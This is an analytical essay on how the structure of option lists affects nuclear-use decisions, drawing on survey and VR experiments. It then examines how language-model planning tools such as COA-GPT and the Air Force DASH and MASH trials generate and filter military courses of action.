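Two political scientists, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, wrote the original scenario for a 2017 study. They modeled it on President Truman's choice in 1945 between dropping atomic bombs on Japanese cities and invading Japan. In Slovic's version, respondents read a mock news story in which inspectors find a secret nuclear weapons facility in Iran and the United States tightens its sanctions. Iranian jets then sink an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 sailors. The United States demands unconditional surrender and, when Iran refuses, invades. Three months later, American troops are moving slowly towards Tehran and will win, but with more American deaths.

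The chairman of the Joint Chiefs then gives the president a report that includes a "shock strategy" of dropping a single large nuclear weapon on Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city. This would end the war quickly, and no more American troops would die. The report recommends neither the strike nor continuing the ground war. Respondents had to say which they would prefer.

That list is already narrow. It has no ceasefire, blockade or negotiation, so respondents who wanted to stop the killing on both sides could not say so. The only non-nuclear option was also the one in which Americans would die.

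Slovic and colleagues varied two numbers in the story. Half the respondents read that the strike would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and the other half read 2 million. The number of American troops who would die in the ground war ranged from 100 to 40,000. One group read no figure for troop deaths and learned instead that the war had caused political tension and public opposition. The percentages below come from counts in the supplement to *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*.

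| American deaths if the ground war continued | Preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 | Preferred a strike that would kill 2 million |
|---|---|---|
| No figure given | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 20.8% | 22.7% |
| 1,000 | 25.5% | 24.7% |
| 8,000 | 35.5% | 31.9% |
| 20,000 | 45.9% | 35.9% |
| 40,000 | 50.0% | 35.9% |

Support rose steadily with the number of American troops at risk, but the number of Iranian deaths mattered much less. When the ground war would kill 1,000 Americans or fewer, respondents supported a strike that would kill 2 million people about as much as one that would kill 100,000. Slovic attributes this to "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims, so both death tolls seem like simply a great many. He expected the difference to matter more once people saw the two figures side by side.

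Support also depended on how the benefit was described. A separate group of 484 people read that a strike would reduce American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000. Fewer people supported this strike than one that reduced deaths from 8,000 to zero, though both would save 8,000 lives. Slovic and colleagues put the probability that this difference was real at about 98 per cent. Some of those respondents may have reasonably objected that a bomb that left 12,000 Americans to die had not really ended the war. Women supported the strikes more often than men whenever the story gave a figure for American deaths, and less often when it gave none.

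### Adding a second bomb

Later in the survey, respondents learned that the military had revised its plan and was considering two places in the city to strike. One strike would kill 100,000 civilians and the other 2 million. Everyone now had the same three options, the ground war and the two strikes, but the larger strike was new to half of them and the smaller strike was new to the other half.

The analysis excludes the group with 12,000 American deaths, which is the main reason that it covers 2,453 people and not all 2,957.

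| | People who first saw the smaller strike (1,227) | People who first saw the larger strike (1,226) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a nuclear strike from two options | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| Chose the smaller strike from three options | 28.2% | 34.9% |
| Chose the larger strike from three options | 4.0% | 5.1% |
| Chose either strike from three options | 32.2% | 40.0% |

Among people who first saw the larger strike, support for using nuclear weapons rose by 12.4 percentage points, and it rose at every level of American deaths. Most of those who had preferred the larger strike (2 million killed) switched to the smaller one (100,000 killed), which did not change total support for nuclear use. The rise came from the 888 people who had originally preferred the ground war, of whom 169 moved to the smaller strike and 7 to the larger one. Only 23 people moved from a strike to the ground war.

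One of the people who changed sides wrote, "I hate that I'm thinking this way", and compared the smaller strike to a bargain. Others weighed 20,000 or 40,000 American soldiers against 100,000 Iranian civilians and decided that the ratio was fair. Afterwards, Slovic and colleagues asked everyone to rate the considerations behind their choice. Of the 169 who moved from the ground war to the smaller strike, 82 per cent said it was moderately or very important that killing 100,000 was better than killing 2 million. Yet 49 per cent also gave that rating to the feeling that nuclear weapons should never be used. Some of these people may have answered carelessly, but others had probably held a principle against nuclear weapons and set it aside when a less terrible option appeared.

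Some respondents who first saw the smaller strike changed their choice after also seeing the larger one. Of those who had chosen the ground war, 39 switched to the smaller strike and 4 to the larger one. Another 45 moved from the smaller strike to the larger one. But 36 people gave up on nuclear weapons altogether, and several of them explained that seeing the two death tolls together had made them reconsider killing civilians at all.

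### Why this is not a decoy effect

A decoy, like the medium popcorn in the cinema example, is a new option that is clearly worse than one already on the list. The decoy effect is the rise in support for that existing option when the decoy is added.

In the Iran survey, the larger strike fits this description. It would end the war as quickly as the smaller one and save as many American troops, but kill twenty times as many civilians. The responses of people who first saw the smaller strike are therefore a proper test of the decoy effect. Slovic and colleagues predicted that the larger strike would make the smaller one more popular, but support for the smaller strike fell from 31.6 to 28.2 per cent. Only 39 of the 839 people who had preferred the ground war switched to the smaller strike.

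One reason is that a decoy works only if people agree that it is worse. Of the 45 people who switched to the larger strike, 73 per cent scored high on a scale of punitive attitudes, which covered topics such as the death penalty, belief in hell and the view that some people deserve to suffer. "End your enemies, once and for all", one wrote. Someone who wants to punish Iran may see the option that kills 2 million people as the better one.

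For the people who first saw the larger strike, by contrast, the new option was the less destructive one, and many chose it. That cannot be a decoy effect, because the new option was itself the most attractive. Slovic and colleagues call it comparative evaluation. People found it hard to judge 100,000 deaths in isolation, so they compared the figure with 2 million, and it seemed acceptable. The article's explanation is that the new option "is not dominant". The usual term is "not dominated", meaning that it is not worse than another option in every respect.

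Earlier press coverage was less precise. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, published in August 2025 while a journal was reviewing the research, called the result a decoy effect and explained it with the price of popcorn. It also reported that people who had rejected a strike "often" changed their minds when they saw the "better bomb". In fact, 19 per cent of those who had rejected the larger strike did so, but under 5 per cent of those who had rejected the smaller one. Post told the magazine that planners raise the chance of nuclear use "just by listing different options". The published results support a narrower claim, since adding the larger strike had almost no effect on the total. The research article's supplement also still mislabels the rise as a decoy effect in several places.

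The Iran survey suggests that a planner who sincerely tries to reduce civilian deaths may make nuclear use more likely by offering a smaller strike to a leader already considering a larger one. Kaysen's proposed 1961 raid was this kind of smaller alternative to SIOP-62. A president's staff would miss this danger if they treated the decoy effect as the main problem and looked only for extreme options added to make a moderate strike look good.

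### Asking the same people twice

Slovic and colleagues changed the list and asked the question again in the same survey, so some of the rise could have come from asking twice. The second question invited respondents to choose again "in light of this new information", which may have suggested that the researchers expected a different answer. The story also gave respondents a reason to change their answer, since the military had apparently found a way to spare 1.9 million people.

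A rise in support for nuclear use doesn't have to mean that anybody was inconsistent. Someone might believe throughout that killing 100,000 civilians to save 20,000 troops is acceptable but killing 2 million is not. That person would choose a ground war over the larger strike, then choose the smaller strike once it was available. Adding the smaller strike would change the choice by offering something the person already found acceptable, not by making it look better in comparison with the other options.

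Comparing the two halves of the survey gives an estimate of how many people were like this. Among those who saw only the smaller strike and the ground war, 31.6 per cent preferred the strike. Random assignment should have made the two halves similar, so if preferences had been steady, about the same share of the other half would have chosen a nuclear strike once the smaller one was available, perhaps 32 per cent allowing for the few who wanted only the larger one. In fact, 40.0 per cent did. Steady preferences would therefore account for 4 to 5 points of the 12.4-point rise, and the remaining 8 points or so need another explanation.

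Comparison with the larger strike is the obvious explanation. Being asked again is a less likely one, because the people who first saw the smaller strike also answered twice, and their total support rose by less than one point. This evidence isn't conclusive, since most of those people had rejected the smaller strike a few minutes earlier and would have had to contradict themselves to choose it. The people who first saw the larger strike had never given an opinion on the smaller one. The 8-point gap may therefore reflect both greater acceptance among people who had the larger strike in mind and a wish to be consistent among people in the comparison group.

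Two further groups would separate these explanations. One would see all three options from the start, and the other would answer the original two-option question twice. The published design has neither, but it does establish that people who ended up with exactly the same list chose differently depending on which options they had seen first, by a margin much too large to be chance. The reasons people reported don't help much. Support for the smaller strike was on average 46 percentage points higher among people who considered it important that 100,000 deaths were better than 2 million. But they rated that reason after they had chosen, and people often find a justification for a decision they have already made.

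### Options that arrive during a decision

The list of options in a crisis usually grows while leaders are using it, as Kennedy's did in October 1962. Mintz, Geva and colleagues (1997) studied this in *The Effect of Dynamic and Static Choice Sets on Political Decision Making*. They pointed out that earlier experiments on political decisions had given people a complete list of options at the start. They compared this static choice set with a dynamic one, in which new options appeared while people were still deciding. Their participants were senior US Air Force officers, who made their decisions on a computer that recorded which information they looked at and in what order.

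Mintz and colleagues proposed that people decide in two stages, first screening out alternatives that fail on something important and then comparing the rest more carefully. The officers in their experiment followed this pattern, and whether the list of alternatives was complete at the start or grew during the decision significantly affected both how they decided and what they chose.

The two-stage account suggests why timing could matter so much. An option on the initial list has to survive the screening, but a leader may compare a later option only with the survivors and never return to the options already rejected. In the missile crisis, ExComm had mostly set aside diplomacy alone before it compared the blockade closely with the air strike. If the same thing happens with nuclear options, a leader who has dismissed negotiation before a smaller strike is proposed will compare that strike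 with a larger one, and perhaps with a conventional war that would bring heavy losses. The Iran survey put respondents in roughly that position, because its scenario had already ruled out negotiation.

Officers' decisions in a laboratory are closer to a real staff's than those of paid online respondents. But the experiment covered international crises in general and did not test nuclear options. It supports the idea that the order of arrival matters, but does not show that it would push a leader towards a nuclear strike.

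### Lists with and without "do not launch"

A president can always decline to use nuclear weapons, but the options that advisers bring may all be strikes. Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, wondered whether a president under pressure would remember that refusing was possible. To test this, she gave some people a list of nuclear options and others a similar list that explicitly included not launching.

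More people chose not to launch when the list included that option. Weiner told Scientific American that those who changed would otherwise have picked the option with the fewest casualties. She concluded that they had wanted not to launch all along but "didn't have the presence of mind" to ask for something that wasn't on the page. Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente describe the same pattern in *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*. Without the option, most people selected some form of retaliation, even when they were deeply uneasy about it, while many chose "no launch" when it was listed.

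The full study is *Choosing to use nuclear weapons*, a manuscript by Weiner, Slovic, Astrid Kause, Post and Moritz Kütt that was still unpublished in early 2026. Neither account gives the number of participants, the percentages or the exact wording, so the size of the effect remains unknown.

The result's meaning depends on the survey's wording. If people whose list left out "do not launch" had to choose one of three strikes to continue, some would have chosen the mildest because the survey gave them no other way to answer. The experiment would then show little about what a president might forget, since nothing forces a president to pick a strike. If people could decline in another way, by leaving the question blank or writing an answer, the result would be good evidence that people treat a list as complete. It would also fit a more general explanation, that people take an entry on an official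 list as a sign that experts consider it reasonable. For example, a president who sees "do not launch" on a briefing page learns that at least one planner thought it worth including.

The Iran survey suggests that listing a non-nuclear option may not be enough to keep people from choosing a nuclear one. The ground war was on everyone's list throughout, in the same format as the strikes, but 169 people left it for the smaller strike. Weiner's work suggests that listing restraint helps people who already want it to choose it. It doesn't follow that people will choose restraint over a nuclear option that looks moderate, especially when the only non-nuclear entry is as unattractive as a long war. A rule requiring a "do not launch" entry would address the omission that Weiner studied but not the comparison that Slovic studied.

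### Eight minutes as president

Weiner and Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, have also put people in something closer to a president's position with a virtual-reality exercise called *The Nuclear Biscuit*, after the nickname for the card of codes that a president carries. The player is sworn in as president and soon hears that nuclear missiles are approaching the United States. The warning might be false, and the player has a few minutes to decide whether to launch American land-based missiles before the attack destroys them. Officials offer three options for retaliation. The exercise ends as a military aide shows the codes needed for a launch.

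Most players launched, but accounts differ on how many. In December 2021, Kütt said that the great majority had picked one of the three options and that "only very few decided not to respond", according to the Guardian report reposted as ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'* (2021). *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles's later interview with Weiner, puts the share who launched at two-thirds, and says they often escalated the conflict despite warnings that the information was uncertain. The two accounts may cover different groups of players, since Weiner and Kütt had been showing the exercise in several places, so it is safer to apply the higher figure only to the early players.

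Weiner and Kütt observed Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. A seminar announcement from the program describes one experiment and two controlled observations, and concludes that the results cast doubt on whether any president would respond to an incoming strike as nuclear policy assumes a rational person would. Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited the transcripts of the play and the interviews in a public archive under the title *Nuclear Biscuit*, though the archive lists no related publication.

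The interviews help to explain the choices. Weiner said that players wished they knew more, but felt "pressure to make a decision anyway". In the interview with Riles, she added that people fall back on learned language and institutional habits, and try to protect missiles when they might have tried to protect people. The briefing may encourage this by presenting the destruction of the land-based missiles as the deadline, although a player who waited could still have retaliated with submarines.

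Unlike respondents to a forced-choice survey, the players could refuse, and some did. Their behavior is therefore stronger evidence than survey answers that a menu of strikes can make people less likely to hold back. But the public summaries do not compare players who saw a "do not launch" entry with players who did not, so they cannot show how much of the launching came from the menu. Time pressure, the sound of an emergency and the player's sense of what a president is supposed to do also pushed players toward launching, and the setting probably did too. Someone who puts on a headset to play the president may launch out of curiosity, or because refusing feels like declining to play. The exercise also concerns the warning of a massive attack, which Chambers and colleagues considered the least likely case in which a president would have to decide.

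### From the public to presidents

Most of the evidence comes from people who will never make such a decision. Respondents to the Iran survey were American adults on Prolific, an online platform that pays people to answer questions. Slovic and colleagues recruited equal numbers of men and women and nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. The sample was well educated, but respondents were not chosen for experience in war or government.

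Post argues that the result extends to leaders because a president has the same kind of brain as everyone else, and "there's a mind involved in this". He has more reason than most academics to believe this, because he trained the officers who advise on strikes. Leaders also have less practice at this decision than their office suggests. Nixon received one briefing on the war plan in his first four years, and the exercises that his 1974 directive called for never took place. Few people become good at a choice they have never rehearsed, so it would be odd if reading about Mashhad for the first time confused a member of the public but not a new president.

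The experiments on officials support this up to a point. *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (Peace Research Center Prague, 2025) summarizes a survey experiment with members of the British parliament and with British and American government employees. Participants were more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a non-nuclear country when the public supported it, and more likely to believe that a national leader would order a strike. Officials' answers therefore can change with the circumstances of a hypothetical nuclear crisis, though public opinion is a legitimate consideration for an elected politician rather than a distortion. The experiment did not directly test lists of options, but it suggests an indirect way the Iran result could affect leaders. If voters find a strike more acceptable when a worse one is listed beside it, a president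 who publishes both options, or whose staff leak them, may find more public support for the smaller strike and feel freer to order it.

In January 2022, members of Congress from both parties and more than 30 senior staff tried the virtual-reality exercise and decided how to answer an incoming attack, according to IFSH's *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill*. This was a demonstration, and the institute reported no results, so it cannot show whether legislators launch more or less often than students.

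There are also strong reasons to doubt that the numbers would carry over to real decisions. Choosing a strike in a survey kills nobody, and people may be more willing to use nuclear weapons in a hypothetical scenario than in a real war. American presidents did not use them in Korea or Vietnam, despite heavy losses and long frustration. Slovic and colleagues acknowledge this restraint but attribute it partly to the memory of Hiroshima, which they think has faded, and to fear of a wider war with the Soviet Union and China.

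The scenario also removes respondents' fear of a nuclear strike in return, because Iran has no nuclear weapons in it. For Kennedy in 1962, the danger of Soviet retaliation dominated the discussion of every military option, including conventional ones. The Iran result is therefore more relevant to a president considering using nuclear weapons first against a weaker country than to one facing Russia or China. Weiner's experiments are closer to the second case, but they have the least published detail.

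Unlike the respondents, a leader can also ask for another option, as Kennedy did repeatedly in October 1962. This ability should protect a president from a list that leaves something out, provided he or she notices the gap. It offers less protection against comparative evaluation. Kennedy asked for a smaller version of the strike already in front of him, which is the kind of option that made respondents in the Iran survey more willing to act.

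Averages also hide how much individual presidents differ. In the Iran survey, 80 per cent of the people who preferred the ground war to the larger strike stayed with the ground war after the smaller strike appeared. Personal attitudes predicted a respondent's choice better than the list did. At the first question, highly punitive people were almost five times as likely to choose a strike as the least punitive, and differences in punitiveness accounted for most of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. Among highly punitive people, 46.9 per cent of Republicans and 46.7 per cent of Democrats chose the smaller strike over the ground war. A president who is firmly for or against using nuclear weapons may choose the same way from any list. The order and contents of the list would matter most when a president was undecided, which is also when advisers would have the most influence.

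Absolute levels of support are even less reliable than differences between groups. Scientific American reports that in Sagan and Valentino's original study, with 20,000 American troops at risk, about 56 per cent of people would approve a strike that killed 100,000 Iranians, and about 48 per cent would approve one that killed 2 million. With the same numbers, Slovic's respondents preferred the strikes 46 and 36 per cent of the time. Differences in wording and sample could easily explain a ten-point gap, which is nearly as large as the effect of adding the smaller strike.

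*People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a review of research since the Cold War, found renewed interest but "not yet a coherent research community", with many one-off studies. The experiments on lists fit that description, since they use different crises, participants and kinds of list, and each has a gap that another might have filled. A more convincing test would give officials or officers the same crisis and randomly vary the complete list they saw at the start. Some lists would include a smaller strike, others would include a "do not launch" entry, and all would have a blank line where participants could write their own option.

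## How machines generate military options now

In the experiments on nuclear choice, researchers wrote every list of options by hand. Planning tools built on language models automate much of that work. The fullest public descriptions of these tools come from an Army research system and a series of Air Force trials. Both deal with conventional war, but a nuclear staff that adopted such a tool would also have to decide what information to give it and what it should discard.

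### From an aim to a page of options

In *COA-GPT* ("COA" stands for course of action), Army researchers Goecks and Waytowich (2024) printed the instructions they gave their model, so outsiders can follow their system more closely than most. They used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, which newer models have since far surpassed, and tested the system in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. A force of 16 units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side.

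The process starts with an instruction. The model's mission was to "destroy all hostile forces", so a plan that persuaded the enemy to withdraw would have failed. Political aims are vaguer. If a president asked for options that would "restore deterrence", the model would have to interpret that phrase, and every draft might rest on the same interpretation, which the president would not see.

The officer also supplies doctrine and data. COA-GPT received the position of every unit and short excerpts from Army doctrine, which named six forms of maneuver, such as envelopment and frontal attack, and a handful of offensive and defensive tasks. It had to order each unit either to move to a point and fight anything on the way or to attack a particular enemy unit. Neither command let a unit hold its fire, so a commander would have seen only plans to attack, without knowing that the software could not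 produce any other kind.

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a planner that would forecast the enemy's likely moves and then draft plans to counter them. The South Korean researchers warn that a wrong forecast can produce plans that fail. In a nuclear crisis, a single explosion might be a deliberate signal, an unauthorized launch or the start of a larger attack, and each calls for different options. If the software plans for only one of these explanations, leaders won't see the options suited to the other two.

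A model can draft a plan in seconds. Goecks and Waytowich required each plan to be feasible, to balance cost and risk against the advantage gained, to accomplish the mission and to differ significantly from the others. But the request they printed is for "a single military course of action", which would leave the model with no other plans to compare it to. They collected five plans for each version of the system and did not measure how much the plans had in common. Because the game plays out almost the same way each time, they attributed the spread in scores to the variety of the plans. After two rounds of scripted comments from a human, average scores rose and the spread shrank, apparently because of the comments. A commander who saw only the final version wouldn't know which approaches the earlier drafts contained.

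A tool that drafts hundreds of options also has to remove near-copies. One common method converts each description into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers, then groups similar descriptions and keeps one from each group. Somebody has to set how similar two descriptions must be to share a group. A loose setting could merge a strike that follows a 24-hour warning with the same strike launched by surprise, a difference that divided Kennedy's advisers in 1962. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025), which uses simulation to find alternatives for ground battles, leaves open how best to group the results for a commander. It also suggests that when time is short, the computer could present each evaluation as it finishes. The commander might then judge the other options against the first to arrive.

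A simulation or a set of rules can then check whether the remaining options are feasible. Goecks and Waytowich ran each plan ten times in the game. Except for one aviation unit on patrol, their simulated enemy moved to fixed positions and defended them, so the test could not show how a thinking opponent would respond. They plan to build more realistic opponents. For a nuclear option, the enemy's response matters more than almost anything else, and nobody has good data on it.

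A rule-based check may require forces, transport and an approved plan for each option. An option can fail because it is impossible or because no one has planned it, and the reader of the final list can't tell which. In 1962 the Joint Chiefs judged a small air strike by their own definition of success, but Kennedy heard them make that judgment.

Ranking plans requires a score. In the Army test, a plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and each retreat over a bridge. Losing a friendly unit therefore cancelled out destroying an enemy one. By this measure the best version of COA-GPT came within 3.4 per cent of a human expert. But COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the other AI systems, and the human lost the fewest. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because their software gave its orders once,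 at the start, while the others could adjust throughout the battle. Doubling the penalty for losses might have changed the ranking, and a commander who saw only the total would not know that the ranking depended on such choices.

Finally, the software summarizes each plan. COA-GPT gives each one a name, a short description and a map with arrows. The description has little room for conditions such as "only in clear weather", so a plan that depends on the weather can look as reliable as one that does not.

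### An illustrative example: 200 drafts, three options

An invented example shows how these losses add up. An enemy has used one nuclear weapon against an American ally, and the president wants options that would stop it from using another. A language model drafts 200 options. The software groups them into nine distinct kinds and checks each kind against existing military plans. Four pass, the software ranks them by speed and military damage, and the president sees the top three.

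| Kind of action | Drafts | Feasibility check | Shown to the president |
|---|---|---|---|
| One low-yield nuclear strike | 74 | Passed | Yes |
| Conventional strike on the unit that fired | 38 | Passed | Yes |
| Nuclear strikes on several bases | 31 | Passed | Yes |
| Higher nuclear alert without a strike | 11 | Passed | No, ranked fourth |
| Cyberattack on command networks | 17 | Failed: no approved plan | No |
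| Naval blockade | 14 | Failed: ships too far away | No |
| Joint sanctions with allies | 8 | Failed: no forces to check | No |
| Private offer of terms | 4 | Failed: no forces to check | No |
| 72-hour pause to establish what happened | 3 | Failed: no forces to check | No |

Grouping the 200 drafts into nine kinds probably does little harm, because most of the 74 low-yield strikes would differ only in target or yield. The feasibility check does more harm, because only the blockade failed for a physical reason. The cyberattack might have been possible, but nobody had an approved plan for it. Sanctions, an offer and a pause failed because the software required forces and timings, which something like a letter to the enemy doesn't have. If the check had covered only whether each action was possible, it would have rejected the blockade and perhaps the cyberattack.

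The president now has one conventional option and two nuclear ones, a small strike and a larger one, as in the Iran survey. Nobody in this example intended that comparison. If briefers add that the system "considered 200 options", the president may also believe the search was exhaustive.

The draft list was still broad, with nine kinds of options, including a pause. A hurried human staff might have written the same three options and never thought of a pause. If an officer had seen the draft before the check, they could have put the pause back, and the software would have widened the president's choice.

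### The Air Force's trials in 2025

The Air Force has published more figures than most about software that drafts options. In 2025 it held three trials in Las Vegas, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first, a two-week event in April. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the service claimed afterwards that AI had made planning seven times faster with no more mistakes than humans.

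In the second trial, in July, six companies and a military software team built tools to choose the best available weapon for a target that someone had already identified. They first watched crews do the job without machines and then had two weeks for the whole project. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, published by the U.S. Department of War (the Pentagon's current name), reports that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as the human teams. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. The official account also rated the software's accuracy "on par" with human performance.

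Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team that ran the trials, sounded less satisfied. He told reporters that human staff had produced three options in about 16 minutes and the software ten in roughly eight seconds, but that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example of a tool that assigned an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud, which can block the weapon's sensor. Breaking Defense points out that such subtle errors are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct.

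The third trial, in September, came closest to producing a full option list. American, Canadian and British personnel and the software had to produce complete courses of action, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting Navy ship. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force account, Henley reports that the best tool's options were 97 per cent "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent for the human teams.

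| Trial and source | Who drafted | Options | Time | Share judged workable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, official account | Software | 30 times the human number | Under 10 seconds | "On par" with humans |
| Second, General Claude | Software | 10 | About 8 seconds | Not all workable |
| Second, General Claude | Humans | 3 | About 16 minutes | No figure |
| Third, official account | Software | No figure | Under a minute | 97% for the best tool |
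| Third, official account | Humans | No figure | About 19 minutes | 48% |

The two accounts of the second trial disagree on quantity, since ten options are about three times as many as three, not 30 times. They probably count different things. Their judgments of quality could both be right if human teams also made many mistakes, because software could then match them and still produce many options that would not work. According to the official account, 70 per cent of one tool's recommendations were valid, and changing a single algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, a tool that produced 6,000 solutions would include about 1,800 bad ones that somebody would have to find.

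General Claude answered that a human would have to check the options "for the foreseeable future". That is practical for ten options, but checking 6,000 at one minute each would take an officer 100 hours. In practice, a second program would have to discard most of them, and the officer would review only the rest.

The third trial's 97 per cent is the most impressive figure, but it compares the best of several tools with human teams in general. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trials, listed several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organizers deliberately had participants solve problems outside their normal training under time pressure. One airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. Both sides received about 20 pages of guidance and weapons data, which the humans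 often forgot or misremembered. The company behind the 97 per cent tool had cleaned up the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them.

These conditions probably lowered the human score and raised the machine's. Experienced planners working with familiar systems should do better than 48 per cent. But the unfamiliarity was partly fair, because a nuclear crisis would be unfamiliar to almost everyone in it. Data preparation is a bigger problem for using such a tool in an emergency, because a staff facing an unexpected crisis would not have a software company on hand to tidy the intelligence first.

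The third trial may also have missed the mistake that caused trouble in the second, which was matching weapons to the wrong weather. Henley reports that the simulation could not fully include weather, so people announced its effects, for example by declaring an airfield closed. Without realistic weather, the trial can't show whether the developers had fixed the mistake. Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations (false statements that a language model makes up), but matching a real weapon to the wrong weather is a planning error, not a hallucination.

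None of the published results include the number of different kinds of action the software proposed, which is the measure that matters for breadth and one that researchers have begun to use in other settings. In the second trial, every solution was by definition a way to attack a chosen target. To illustrate variety in the third, Ohlund described a bomber that could approach by several routes, each needing different refueling, surveillance or cyber support. Those differences could decide whether a crew survives, but a president choosing between a strike and a blockade would regard all the routes as one option.

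Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the third trial and was skeptical at first, told the Air Force that some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. People who build on such outputs could also become anchored to them.

### The 2026 trials

In May 2026 the Air Force combined the steps in a two-week trial called MASH. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes three tools used in sequence. The first recommends possible actions against a target. The second ranks the weapons or other capabilities best suited to each action. The third starts with the highest-ranked match, adds the support it needs, such as refueling or jamming, and then moves on to the next.

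Most of the sorting therefore takes place before a complete option exists. If time runs out or somebody sets a cutoff, the lowest-ranked matches never become options. A poor match might have worked well with the right support, but the tool that adds support would never reach it. An action that the first tool fails to recommend can't appear later either. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that in each simulation, three different teams had built the three tools, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them. An officer looking at the last screen would need to check each tool's output separately to find where an option had disappeared.

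Ohlund wants computers to consider "every possible multi-domain effect" and give commanders the "highest quality menu of decisions". The tools may well find combinations of air, space and cyber forces that a single officer would miss, since few officers know all of those fields. But the effects considered are all effects on a target, and the process has no obvious place for a decision to leave the target alone.

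There is less evidence on how well MASH worked than there is for the 2025 trials. Captain Adam Sochia, an Air Force battle manager, said that one task had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour the week before, and that with the tool they could finish five or six in that time. Some of that gain could have come from a week's practice. The Air Force was still analyzing the data when Ohlund spoke to DefenseScoop, and he said the early trends were similar to those of previous trials. Neither Sochia nor Ohlund said what share of the options were workable.

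After the 2024 experiment, the Army tried a newer version of COA-GPT at a large exercise at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). Officers can now show the software what they want by drawing on a shared map, which might reduce errors caused by vaguely worded aims. The Army still describes it as an experimental testbed and plans to study how such tools change the work of planning staffs.

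### In use, on trial and on paper

The system US forces use most visibly in war is the Maven Smart System, which handles targets and combines intelligence and operational data on one display. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that Maven has more than 50,000 users, from troops in the field to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the president (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He credited Maven and a companion data platform with helping US forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the 2026 campaign against Iran, and said that coordinating targeting in the region now takes hours instead of weeks. These figures are the Pentagon's own, and the same testimony asked Congress for significant investment.

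Stanley's statement describes faster targeting and shared information. It does not describe Maven drafting options for the president, though a shared display that already reaches the White House would be a convenient way to deliver them. Park and colleagues cite reports that Anthropic's language model Claude works within Maven to analyze intelligence and prioritize potential targets. If those reports are correct, a language model already ranks targets in a system used in combat.

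Thunderforge is closer to planning. The trade publication MeriTalk reported in 2025 that the Pentagon had given the company Scale AI a prototype contract for AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. The agents would simulate scenarios and "refine proposed courses of action". The Indo-Pacific and European commands were to receive them first. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, reposted from the news site Defense One, reports that Indo-Pacific Command was about to use Thunderforge to assess courses of action in its annual Pacific Sentry exercise.

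| Public status | System | Relevance to option lists |
|---|---|---|
| In use | Maven Smart System | Speeds up targeting and gives commanders a shared picture |
| In use | GenAI.mil | Gives more than 1.2 million Pentagon users general AI tools |
| On trial | DASH and MASH tools | Match weapons to targets and draft courses of action |
| On trial | COA-GPT | Drafts and revises ground battle plans |
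| Prototype | Thunderforge | Simulates plans and refines them for regional commands |
| Planned | European Command's "agentic" headquarters project | Would use AI agents in decision-making |
| Proposed | Park and colleagues' planner | Would automate planning from intelligence to choice of option |

The boundaries in the table are less firm than they look. Breaking Defense reported in January 2026 that none of the tools from the third DASH trial was ready for operational use, and that drafting options was one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. Park and colleagues write that military secrecy makes it hard to assess how mature any of these systems are. Some tools could be more capable than forces admit, or less capable than their publicity implies.

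### What is known about nuclear planning

No public source shows an AI system drafting nuclear options for US Strategic Command. Its commanders have spoken about AI in general terms, mainly as a way to handle information faster. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton said advanced systems could "inform us faster and more efficiently" and give leaders more "decision space", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. He added that the military must never let AI make the decisions. In Senate testimony he also emphasized data integration and decision support as part of modernizing nuclear command systems.

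"Decision space" could mean more time or more options. Faster processing of radar and satellite data might give a president a few more minutes with the same list, while a drafting tool might add options without saving any time. *Statement of General Anthony J. Cotton* (Cotton, 2025) lists missile threat assessment, nuclear operations and communications among the command's responsibilities, so "decision support" could refer to software for any of them. Cotton's remarks fit better with quicker warning than with a longer list of options.

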